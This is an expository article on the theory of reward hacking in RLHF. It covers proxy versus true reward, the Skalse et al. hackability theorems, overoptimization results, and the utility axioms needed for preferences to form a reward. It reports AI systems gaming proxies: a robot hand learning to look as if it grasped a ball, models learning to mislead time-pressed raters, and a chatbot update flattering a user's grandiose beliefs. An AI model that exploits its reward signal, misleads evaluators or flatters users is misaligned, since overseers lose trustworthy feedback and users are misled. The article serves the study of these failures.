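# What Counts as the True Reward in Formal Analyses of RLHF

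## RLHF and the reward it is meant to serve

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of what it does. Developers use it mainly on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximize reward, and a designer has to supply the reward function, a rule that turns each thing the system does into a number. That works for a game with a score, though it can go wrong even there. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) recalls a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. Nobody has a rule for scoring "a helpful answer", so in RLHF a neural network learns one from people's choices.

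RLHF goes back to "preference-based reinforcement learning", which two groups introduced independently in 2011, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). The current name came about ten years later. The survey covers only methods in which human feedback is "the only source of truth about the objective". That describes RLHF well, but it is a problem for anyone proving theorems about RLHF, because a theorem about training going wrong needs a standard of correctness other than the one used in training.

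### One prompt, start to finish

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, use an example from PRISM, a dataset of preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries. A user asked, "Do you know who the South African president is?" One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and suggested checking a current source. The user preferred the second answer.

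PRISM compares answers from different models. In RLHF itself, developers usually draw both answers in a comparison from the model they are training, which has already learned to imitate answers written by people. Theorists call such a model a policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible responses to each prompt. Generating an answer means drawing one at random from that distribution. The model before optimization is the reference policy.

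A choice between two answers is not yet a score. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and serves to rank things from paired comparisons. It assumes that every response has a reward r, and that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

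If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. Developers take a pretrained language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. The result is the reward model. If it gives the Ramaphosa answer 2 and the Zuma answer 0, the user's choice had a probability of 88%, and training changes little. If the scores are reversed, the choice had a probability of 12%, and training raises the Ramaphosa score relative to the Zuma score.

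The formula depends only on differences between rewards. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to this prompt leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot show whether both answers were good or both were bad.

Next the reward model takes the rater's place. The policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of the answers that score well. Left alone, this can carry the policy a long way from the kind of text the raters saw, so developers subtract a penalty:

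maximize: average r − τ × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the optimized policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the logarithm of each response's new probability divided by its old one, averaged over the responses the optimized policy produces. An unchanged policy has a divergence of zero. A policy that goes from choosing evenly between two answers to choosing one of them 90% of the time has a divergence of about 0.37. The parameter τ sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence.

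This problem has an exact solution: the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/τ). Suppose the reference policy gives the Ramaphosa answer 10% of the time and the Zuma answer 90%, with rewards 2 and 0 as before. At τ = 1 the optimized policy gives the Ramaphosa answer 45% of the time. At τ = 0.5 it does so 86% of the time, and at τ = 0.25 nearly always. In practice, training only approximates this solution through many small updates, but theorists often work with the exact form.

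Best-of-n sampling gets a similar effect with no further training. It draws n responses from the reference policy, scores each with the reward model, and returns the top one. This also shifts the distribution of answers, by a KL divergence that many papers have computed as log n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the better one with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, and the divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69, but the formula gives 5.9 at n = 1,000 and keeps growing with n. The formula is close when each response is very unlikely, as is usual with long text.

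KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that reinforcement learning requires a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization.

### True reward and proxy reward

Formal analyses add a second reward function to the one the network learned. The true reward, written R, is the function assumed to measure how good a response or policy really is. The proxy reward is the function that training optimizes in its place, which in RLHF is normally the reward model's score. Loosely, reward hacking occurs when optimization raises the proxy reward at the expense of the true one.

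Definitions of reward hacking vary. Skalse and colleagues, who gave the first formal one, call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy ends up with less true reward than the policy it started from. Applied papers often use looser definitions. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) also counts cases in which true quality merely stops improving as the proxy reward rises.

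Checking any of these conditions requires R, which RLHF does not provide, so authors assume that it exists. Ono and colleagues explicitly assume that a true reward function "that mirrors human preference exists". They add that it is generally unknown, which is why people train a reward model. Their experiments need an actual function, so they use a larger reward model as the true reward.

Others define the true reward differently. For Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, it is an unobserved objective that captures "what developers actually want". Liu and colleagues speak of a "true but unobserved utility". *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) states that in RLHF "there is no true reward function", but a few lines later equates the true reward with the human's intent. The two statements can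 be reconciled, since nobody has written R down but the equations still require a symbol for it.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) defines the true reward much more concretely, as an expert's verdict, such as a physician's review of a drafted clinical note. These verdicts are expensive but can be bought. The method buys a small number of them and uses them to correct a cheap automatic judge before optimizing against that judge. The paper's bound on the final model's loss measures loss according to the expert, so it does not cover kinds of error that the expert tends to miss.

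Raters' preferences, a company's wishes and a physician's verdict can disagree about the same response. The symbol R can stand for any of these, depending on the paper, and a result proved for one does not carry over to the others without an argument.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the usual explanation for why even a small error in the proxy can matter. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

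Dandapanthula and colleagues show the mechanism with a toy model. A language model nearly always gives a good output, with true reward 0, and occasionally a bad one, with true reward −1. The judge scores good outputs correctly but scores bad ones too high. Suppose bad outputs make up 1% of the total and the judge scores them 1 instead of −1. Because the judge is wrong only on these rare outputs, its mean squared error on typical samples is just 0.04. But optimizing against the judge with τ = 0.1 multiplies the weight of each bad output, relative to good ones, by exp(10), or about 22,000. Bad outputs then go from 1% of what the model produces to more than 99%.

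Less lopsided errors can also reduce the true reward gained. Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus independent random noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Then a response that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is, on average, only 1 point above average in true reward, because the other point is noise. Gao and colleagues point out that this kind of noise can slow the rise in true reward but never make it fall. In their experiments the true reward did fall, which they attribute mainly to the reward model's behaviour on responses unlike those in its training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

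Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. It resembles overfitting, but Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the two are different. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones by the same measure, whereas an overoptimized model improves on the proxy even on new prompts, but the proxy no longer tracks the true reward.

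### Two gaps

Gao and colleagues distinguish two gaps that the word "proxy" conflates: one between the reward model and the labels (the choices it was trained on), and one between those labels and what people intend. Their experiments cover only the first, and they name this as the main limitation of their work.

The South African example shows how independent the two are. Suppose the user had not known that Zuma was out of office and had picked the first answer. A reward model that predicted this user perfectly would match the labels exactly and still reward a wrong answer. Gao and colleagues mention an actual case from 2017, in which a simulated robot hand learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The raters' choices did not match what they wanted. Lambert adds that the people who label data in a controlled setting are not the people who later use the chatbot, and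 that preference data may give too much weight to sounding supportive. One of his examples is a GPT-4o update of April 2025, after which the model encouraged a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three reward functions. The oracle reward is what developers truly want, such as a correct answer, and in practice it comes from experts with no time limit. The human reward is the judgment of individual raters who are short of time. The training reward automatically imitates the human reward. They note that earlier work on reward hacking mostly concerns policies that exploit the training reward. The same is true of most theorems and experiments since.

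This is partly a practical matter, since held-out labels can be used to measure how well a reward model matches raters' labels, but no dataset records intent. The Bradley–Terry model also plays a part. If raters' choices are random draws whose probabilities come from R, then labels are noisy but unbiased evidence about R. With enough comparisons, the reward model recovers R up to a constant for each prompt, at least for responses like those the raters compared. The remaining error comes from limited data and from responses no rater saw. If confident prose fools a rater every time, this scheme does not count that as an error, because the consistent mistake becomes part of R.

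Results like those of Skalse and colleagues hold for any two reward functions, so in principle one can also apply them to the gap between labels and intent. Doing so requires specifying which function represents intent.

### What could stand in for R

For some tasks the true reward R is easy to specify. A program passes its tests or fails them, and developers now train models directly on such checks. Liu and colleagues observe that this works only where someone can verify the output objectively, which leaves out helpfulness, safety, tone and style. For everything else, it remains open what can serve as R, and whether a theorem about R has any bearing on a real language model if nothing fixed can. A candidate has to assign a value to every possible response, including responses nobody has read, and those values have to be the same before and after training.

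The most readily available candidate for the true reward is the raters' recorded choices, which RLHF already uses. Raters differ, though, and Liu and colleagues ask whether the target should be an average, a subgroup's preferences, each person's own preferences or some compromise. Another candidate is the judgment of a better-informed rater, one with more time, expertise or help. Many experimenters instead use a gold reward model, a large fixed reward model that supplies the labels and is treated as the truth. Others use a model judge, which is a language model that scores responses or picks the better of two. Others use win rates, the share of comparisons in which people prefer one model's response to another's.

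Some theorists replace the single R with a plausible set, which contains all the reward functions that the evidence does not rule out, or with a probability distribution over such functions. Others let the reward change over time, because users' preferences may shift as they talk to the model. An analysis can also define the objective by how often people prefer one response to another, without assuming that a reward function underlies those preferences.

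## What the hackability theorems assume about the true reward

Whether a candidate can stand in for the true reward R depends on what the theorems require R to be. This section starts with the requirements of Skalse and colleagues, because several of the later results build on their definition of hackability.

### Hackable pairs

Take an environment and a set of policies. Write J₁(π) for the average total reward that policy π earns under a reward function R₁, and J₂(π) for the same under R₂. The two rewards are hackable on that set if it contains two policies π and π′ with

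J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two reward functions are unhackable if no switch from one policy to another raises expected return under one while lowering it under the other. A pair can therefore be unhackable even if one reward separates two policies that the other rates equal. A pair is always unhackable if one reward is trivial, meaning it rates all policies the same, or if the two rewards are equivalent, meaning they rank all policies the same way. Skalse and colleagues asked whether any other unhackable pairs exist.

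Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which gives it eight possible plans. The true reward is one point per room, written [1, 1, 1]. If the designer forgets the kitchen and uses the proxy [1, 1, 0], the two rewards never rank two plans in opposite orders. Plans that differ under the proxy differ by at least one point, and the kitchen is worth only one point, so it can make them tie under the true reward but can't reverse their order. If the designer mentions only the attic, with the proxy [1, 0, 0], the pair of rewards becomes hackable. Cleaning only the attic beats cleaning the bedroom and kitchen by 1 to 0 under the proxy, but loses by 1 to 2 under the true reward.

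Rounding can cause a similar problem. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy of one point per room is unhackable, because any two rooms are worth more than any single one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

Even the harmless-looking proxy [1, 1, 0] is unhackable only if the robot never acts at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time earns, on average, 1.5 points of true reward and 0.5 of proxy reward. A robot that cleans only the attic earns 1 of each. The two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders, so the pair is hackable.

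### Why almost every proxy is hackable

The coin toss matters because average reward is linear. For a robot, the occupancy measure records how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps usually counting for less. Average reward is the sum, over all states and actions, of this frequency times the reward. For a language model that gives a single response to a prompt, the frequencies are simply the response probabilities:

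J(π) = sum over responses y of π(y) × R(y)

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with true rewards 0, 1 and 2 and proxy rewards 0, 1 and 3. A policy that always gives the middle response has an expected reward of 1 under both. A policy that gives the top response with probability 0.4 and the bottom one otherwise has an expected true reward of 0.8 and an expected proxy reward of 1.2. The pair of rewards is therefore hackable, even though both rank the three responses in the same order.

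A mixture that gives the top response with probability p earns 2p in true reward and 3p in proxy reward. It overtakes the middle response at p = 1/2 under the true reward and at p = 1/3 under the proxy, so any p between those values gives a reversal, not just 0.4. The reversals disappear only if the proxy places the middle response exactly halfway between the other two, as the true reward does.

Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 1 extends this to every environment with finitely many states and actions. It applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning that the set includes some policy along with every policy that differs from it slightly. On such a set, any unhackable pair of non-trivial rewards must be equivalent. The proof shows that two policies with equal value under R₁ must also have equal value under R₂.

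1. Pick a policy inside the open set and shrink the occupancy measures of the two tied policies towards it until both lie inside the open set as well. Because average reward is linear, the shrunken versions are still tied under R₁.
2. Consider all the occupancy measures that R₁ rates the same as the first shrunken policy. They form a flat sheet (with three responses, a straight line across the triangle of possible policies). R₂ has such a sheet through the same point. If the sheets differed, they would cross there and leave a wedge in which R₁ is higher and R₂ lower. The open set extends in every direction, so some of its policies would lie in the wedge and make the pair hackable. The sheets must therefore coincide.
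3. The second shrunken policy lies on R₁'s sheet, hence on R₂'s, so R₂ rates the shrunken policies equal. Linearity carries the tie back to the original two.

Ties under one reward are thus ties under the other. Unhackability already excludes reversals, so the two rankings are identical.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a paper mainly about learned models of how an environment responds to actions, contains another proof that does not rely on linearity in the reward. If some small change in a policy's probabilities raises J₁ and lowers J₂, then a short step in that direction and a short step in the opposite direction give two policies that J₁ and J₂ rank in opposite orders. If no such change exists anywhere in the open set, the two rankings must agree everywhere.

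Training seldom produces bad policies, but Skalse and colleagues show that considering only good ones does not avoid the result. The set of policies whose proxy reward is within some small distance of the best still contains an open set, as does the set of nearly deterministic policies. In the three-response case, giving the top response 90% of the time and the bottom one 10% earns 2.7 in proxy reward and 1.8 in true reward. Giving the top response 84% of the time and the middle one 16% earns 2.68 and 1.84. Both policies are close to the best possible, but the two rewards order them differently.

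### Finite sets of policies, and a correction

The situation changes when there are finitely many policies. If the only policies are to always give the bottom, middle or top response, the proxy 0, 1, 3 is equivalent to the true reward 0, 1, 2. The proxy 0, 2, 2 is not equivalent but is unhackable, because it turns one strict preference into a tie and reverses none.

Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 2 was meant to guarantee a nontrivial proxy that is unhackable with respect to the true reward but not equivalent to it, for any finite set containing at least two policies with different occupancy measures. The proof moves gradually from the true reward R₁ to its negative, −R₁, avoiding trivial rewards. Every preference is reversed by the end, so some preference must be the first to change, and it becomes a tie before it reverses. The reward at that tie is the required proxy.

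The condition turned out to be slightly too weak. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds the requirement that the occupancy measures not all lie on one line. The prompt about the South African president shows why this is needed. It has only two possible answers, so the probability of the Ramaphosa answer fully describes a policy. A reward can favour a higher probability, favour a lower one, or be indifferent. If the true reward favours a higher one, these proxies are respectively equivalent, hackable and trivial, and no other kind is possible. The original proof works with the extra condition, and Theorem 1 is unaffected.

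A language model fits neither case exactly. It samples its responses at random, so it has infinitely many policies available. But a network has far fewer parameters than there are possible long responses, so the policies it can reach form a thin surface in the space of all policies. That surface contains no open set, so Theorem 1 does not strictly apply. Skalse and colleagues give examples showing that infinite sets of this kind sometimes allow interesting unhackable pairs and sometimes do not. Suppose the bottom, middle and top responses have true rewards 0, 1 and 2 and proxy rewards 0, 0 and 1. If the available policies are the top response and all mixtures of the bottom and middle ones, the pair is unhackable. If they are the middle response and all mixtures of the bottom and top ones, it is hackable. For a real model, hackability depends on whether the model can come close to two policies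 that the rewards order differently. It is hard to see what would prevent that in a model with billions of parameters, but the theorem does not prove it.

### What R has to be

Theorem 1 holds for every pair of reward functions, so it applies even if nobody knows R or can compute it. It does assume that R assigns a fixed score to every response (or, in longer tasks, to each action in each state) and that policies are ranked by their average score.

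The hackability theorems assume that each response has a fixed true reward and that policies are ranked by their average reward. Either assumption can fail. Suppose people value a story partly because the chatbot has not told the same one to everybody else. The story's value then depends on how often the policy produces it, so a fixed reward cannot capture it. Or suppose the bottom, middle and top responses have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and a hospital prefers a model that always gives the middle response to one that gives the top response 60% of the time and the bottom one 40%. The second model has the higher average reward, 1.2 against 1, so the hospital is not ranking policies by average reward, at least with these rewards. Ranking gambles by their averages requires preferences to satisfy certain axioms, and people's preferences may not.

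Skalse and colleagues use a small example to show how many preferences reward functions cannot express. An agent moves between two states and in each state chooses which one to be in next. It has four deterministic policies: always go to state 0, always go to state 1, stay put, or keep switching. There are 24 strict orderings of these policies, and reward functions can produce only 12 of them. For example, no reward function can rank both staying put and switching above the other two. With the discounting used in the example, the average value of the two "always go to" policies equals three quarters of the value of staying put plus one quarter of the value of switching, whatever the rewards are, so the "always go to" policies cannot both be worth less than each of the others. This restriction does not matter for a single chatbot reply, since the whole reply can count as one action with its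 own reward. It matters more for agents that act over many steps.

The theorem also applies to two candidates for R, such as one reward that captures what ordinary raters prefer and another that captures what experts prefer. Unless the two rank all policies identically or one is trivial, some change of policy increases one reward and decreases the other. Both rewards must be specified to determine which policies they rank differently and how much each reward would change.

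Skalse and colleagues make a similar point about a designer who rewards only a narrow task, such as washing dishes, and hopes that maximizing this reward will not violate anyone's broader values. If those broader values are the true reward, the narrow reward is a hackable proxy for them. To avoid this, the reward would have to encode broad human values, which they think may be intractable. They therefore suggest looking at methods that do not simply maximize a reward, such as imitating people or optimizing under constraints. They advise using learned rewards, including those in RLHF, to train a policy in a controlled setting, and validating the policy before deploying it. They also warn against drawing strong conclusions, because their definition is so strict.

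### Hackable does not mean hacked

Two rewards are hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, however small the difference and however unlikely training is to reach those policies. In the three-response case, when the proxy favours the worse of two policies, that policy's true reward is less than a third of a point lower than the other's, on a scale from 0 to 2.

Standard optimization would not cause even that loss. Under the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective, the average true reward changes with 1/τ at a rate equal to the covariance of the two rewards under the current policy. This covariance is never negative when the two rewards rank the responses alike, so the true reward never falls as 1/τ grows. The policy ends up giving the top response almost every time, provided the reference policy gave it some chance. This kind of training therefore never hacks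 the pair 0, 1, 2 and 0, 1, 3, even though the pair is hackable.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge the problem and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They attribute the problem mainly to the symmetry of their definition. Behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true reward counts against a proxy just as much as the reverse, yet optimization is unlikely to find it. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They still worry about simple behaviour of this kind, because it might appear early in training, lead people to trust the proxy, and then disappear as optimization continues. They suggest softening the definition by ignoring reversals below some size, or by weighting each reversal by the probability that training encounters it. The second option needs assumptions about how training moves through the space of policies,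 which their theorems avoid.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often optimizing a proxy lowers the true reward. They generated thousands of small artificial environments, such as grids and trees, and drew two random rewards for each, one of which served as the true reward. They blended it with the other in varying proportions to make ten proxies at different distances from it. They then optimized each proxy increasingly hard and checked whether the true reward dropped below its earlier peak. By Theorem 1, almost all of these pairs of true reward and proxy are hackable, but the true reward dropped in only 19.3% of the experiments. Because the experiments used random rewards in toy environments, they are weak evidence about the rate for language models, but they show how much more common hackability can be than an actual drop in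 the true reward.

### Results that assume more

To predict an actual loss, or to prevent one, theorists have to assume more about R than that it exists.

Karwowski and colleagues assume that the true reward R lies within a known angle of the proxy. The possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces, whose corners are deterministic policies. Each reward is a direction in that space, and optimization moves in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90°, both rewards rise at first. When the path reaches a face, it has to continue along that face, and the true reward may then fall. In the three-response case, the two rewards are about 11° apart.

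If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, it is safe to stop optimizing when the proxy reward gained per unit of distance falls below a threshold proportional to sin θ. Until then, no reward within θ of the proxy has gone down. In the experiments, this rule prevented every drop but gave up an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The rule requires a value for θ, which Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating from an expensive source of true reward such as expert judgment. If the estimate is too low, the guarantee no longer holds.

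In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) assume that the proxy omits some of the attributes of the world that a person cares about. The true reward rises strictly with each attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs. Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The true reward is the sum of the four, the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, and the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose the system starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a true reward of 16. Optimizing the proxy can take it through 5, 5, 5 and 5, where the true reward is 20. If attributes cannot go below zero, it ends at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0. The proxy reward has then risen from 2 to 14.1, while the true reward has fallen from its initial 16 to 14.1.

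They also prove exactly when the loss has no limit. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall a long way. Optimizing any proxy that omits an attribute then eventually drives the true reward arbitrarily low. The assumption that more of an attribute is always better fits revenue better than text, where length or caution helps only up to a point. They propose that the person keep revising the proxy to cover whichever attributes matter most at the time, which requires the person to know which ones those are.

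*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a proxy that rewards the right goal but also gives a small reward for an intermediate state on the way to it. In the paper's main example, an agent that goes for the final goal must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state, so its average proxy reward is higher if it stays in the intermediate state forever. The error is to confuse a state's reward with its value, which is the future reward it leads to. A rater who rewards useful intermediate steps could easily make this error.

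Best-of-n sampling allows a more precise analysis because only n varies. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) rank all responses by proxy score and let u be a response's percentile, from 0 to 1. Best-of-n picks percentile u with density n × uⁿ⁻¹, which shifts towards the top as n grows, so the average true reward is a function of n. They state that for any bounded, non-negative true reward, this function either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. The average true reward can therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall (hacking), or fall and then rise, which they call reward grokking.

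A bounded true reward R does not guarantee that the average true reward changes direction at most once as n grows. Suppose R is 36u − 64u² + (100/3)u³ at percentile u of the proxy score, with u running from 0 to 1. It climbs from 0 to 6.3 near the 42nd percentile, dips to 4.8 near the 86th, and ends at 5.3. Best-of-n then gives an average true reward of 5.00 at n = 1, 5.33 at n = 2, 5.03 at n = 10 and 5.26 at n = 100, so the average changes direction twice. The proof applies a theorem about averaging a fixed function over changing distributions, but the function it averages also changes with n. For best-of-n, the conclusion holds if R changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. Checking this condition requires some access to R, because it concerns how R relates to the proxy.

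The same is true of their remedy, an algorithm called HedgeTune that looks for the n at which the true reward peaks. It needs a one-time sample of responses labeled with true rewards, which they suggest getting from a model judge or from a reward model too expensive for everyday use. In a synthetic test, they took 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the proxy wrong only for the top 5%. With this tuning, a softened version of best-of-n achieved about 10% more true reward than the ordinary version once n reached about 50.

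| Result | Assumption about R | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Skalse and colleagues, Theorem 1 | A fixed reward whose average ranks policies | On any policy set containing an open set, every non-trivial proxy that is not equivalent to R is hackable |
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | Continuous and strictly increasing in several attributes, some missing from the proxy | Under an exact condition, optimizing the proxy lowers the true reward without limit |
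| Karwowski and colleagues | Linear in the occupancy measure and within a known angle of the proxy | Stopping at a computable point avoids any drop in true reward |
| *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* | No reward for the stepping stone that the proxy slightly rewards | The agent can stay at the stepping stone forever |
| Khalaf and colleagues | Bounded and non-negative; for best-of-n it must also change direction at most once along the proxy score | The true reward turns at most once as n grows |

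## When preferences can be written as a reward

Theorem 1 assumes a true reward R, but RLHF starts from raters' preferences. A reward can reproduce those preferences only if they are consistent in particular ways.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out the conditions in the 1940s, as four axioms about preferences between lotteries. A lottery is any set of outcomes with a probability for each. A language model's policy is a lottery because it gives every possible response some probability. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) start from the same four axioms to ask which goals a reinforcement learning system can pursue.

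### The four axioms

Completeness requires that, for every pair of lotteries, either one is better or the two are exactly as good as each other. Suppose a patient asks a chatbot about a frightening test result, and a rater feels that neither a blunt, thorough answer nor a gentle, patchy one is better. The rater may be indifferent, which completeness allows, or may have no preference at all, which it rules out. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, uses a small-improvement test to separate the two cases. Suppose the blunt answer has a typo, and the rater prefers a corrected version to the original. If the original and the gentle answer were equally good, the corrected version would be better than the gentle one. If the rater still feels that neither is better, the original and the gentle answer were not equally good. No reward can reproduce these judgments, because the gentle answer's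 reward would have to equal those of both blunt versions, which differ.

Transitivity requires that a rater who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C. A rater might prefer a long answer to a medium one, and a medium one to a short one, because the longer answer is more detailed each time, but still prefer the short answer to the long one because the long one is tiresome. No reward can represent these preferences, because it would have to score the long answer above the medium one, the medium one above the short one, and the short one above the long one. Pooled preferences can form such a cycle even when each rater's own preferences are consistent, as Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) note in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*.

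Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, never changes which of the two is better. Suppose a developer wants the most helpful model that makes errors in at most 10% of its answers. A bold model scores 10 for helpfulness and errs 20% of the time, while a cautious one scores 4 and never errs, so the developer picks the cautious one. If each model instead refuses half of its requests at random, with refusals scoring 0 and containing no errors, the bold model errs 10% of the time, which is acceptable. The developer now picks the bold model, because it scores 5 and the cautious one scores 2. No fixed reward per response can produce this reversal, because the refusals add the same amount to both averages. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar reversal for constrained problems in general.

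RLHF's training objective also violates independence if the model's random sampling counts as a lottery. Suppose two answers have equal reward and the reference policy chooses evenly between them. Because of the KL penalty, choosing evenly scores higher than always giving either answer, but independence requires all three policies to score the same. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) resolves a similar conflict, over bonuses for random behaviour, by applying independence only to randomness in the environment.

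Suppose a rater ranks an excellent answer above an adequate one, and the adequate one above instructions for making a nerve agent. The continuity axiom then requires some gamble between the excellent answer and the instructions to be exactly as good as the adequate answer. The chance of getting the instructions might be one in a billion, but it can't be zero. A developer who prefers the adequate answer to every gamble that carries any chance of the instructions breaks the axiom. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, analyze this attitude using a theorem that Hausner proved in 1954. They replace the single reward with two numbers, so that options are compared first by the chance of avoiding the disaster, and by ordinary reward only when those chances are equal.

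Ranking models by their chance of disaster, and using helpfulness only to break ties, works badly for language models. A model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so two models would hardly ever tie on the chance of disaster, and helpfulness would hardly ever count. A single reward with a huge penalty for disaster is a workable substitute. If the three answers are worth 2, 1 and −1,000,000, a gamble between the best and worst answers is as good as the middle answer when the chance of disaster is about one in a million.

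### What the numbers measure

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem states that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if each outcome can be assigned a number so that the preferred lottery is always the one with the higher average. These numbers are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. If the worst response is assigned 0 and the best 1, the reward of any other response is its break-even probability.

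This is how the rewards 0, 1, 2 and 0, 1, 3 in the previous section differ. They rank the three responses in the same order but give the middle one different break-even probabilities.

RLHF raters compare single responses, not gambles over responses, so the Bradley–Terry model infers the size of reward differences from how consistently raters choose one response over another. But consistency is a poor guide to how much a difference matters. Nearly every rater will choose an answer without a typo over the same answer with one, so the model assigns a large difference in reward to a trivial fault. Theorem 1 requires rewards spaced so that their averages rank policies in order of preference, and ordinary comparison data cannot confirm that Bradley–Terry rewards are spaced this way.

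### Rewards that add up over time

An agent that acts over many steps normally collects a reward at each step. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that any goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of such rewards. Bowling and colleagues describe a goal as a set of preferences between lotteries over histories, which are full sequences of observations and actions. If these preferences satisfy the four axioms, they can always be written as a reward. The reward for a step is the value of the history through that step minus the value of the history before it.

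This reward can depend on everything that happened earlier. Reinforcement learning usually assumes a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest observation and action. To guarantee one, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Let t be a step, A and B two possible continuations, and u the value of a history. The axiom requires

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

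where the discount γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and does not depend on A or B. They state the axiom purely in terms of preferences, as indifference between two lotteries. When γ(t) is 1, for instance, an even chance of "t, then A" or B alone must be exactly as good as an even chance of "t, then B" or A alone. They prove that the five axioms hold if and only if a Markov reward r exists with u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h) for every history h.

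A simple preference can break the fifth axiom. Suppose an agent asks whether it may delete some old files. Deleting them is better than keeping them if the user says yes, and worse if the user says no. Since γ(t) cannot be negative, an earlier step can shrink the advantage of deletion but never reverse it. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) reached a closely related result in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*. They assume that preferences are memoryless, and need a stronger condition to get a plain sum of rewards without discounting.

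In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) start from a task in a known environment and look for a reward that expresses it. The task can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of histories. They prove that each of these kinds includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. One example is crossing a grid by always moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

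In a simpler version, a coding agent edits two files and may indent with tabs or spaces, as long as both files match. Let T₁ and T₂ be the rewards for using tabs in the first and second files, and S₁ and S₂ the rewards for using spaces. The two consistent policies earn T₁ + T₂ and S₁ + S₂, while the two inconsistent ones earn T₁ + S₂ and S₁ + T₂. Both pairs have the same total, so the consistent policies cannot both earn more than the inconsistent ones.

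Some of the counterexamples are less natural. In one, the designer accepts one policy and rejects another that differs only in how it acts in a state neither policy reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases because the two policies produce identical histories. Tasks like the tabs and spaces example violate their fifth axiom.

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. They tested it in small random environments, mostly with four states and three actions, using 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less similar. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them.

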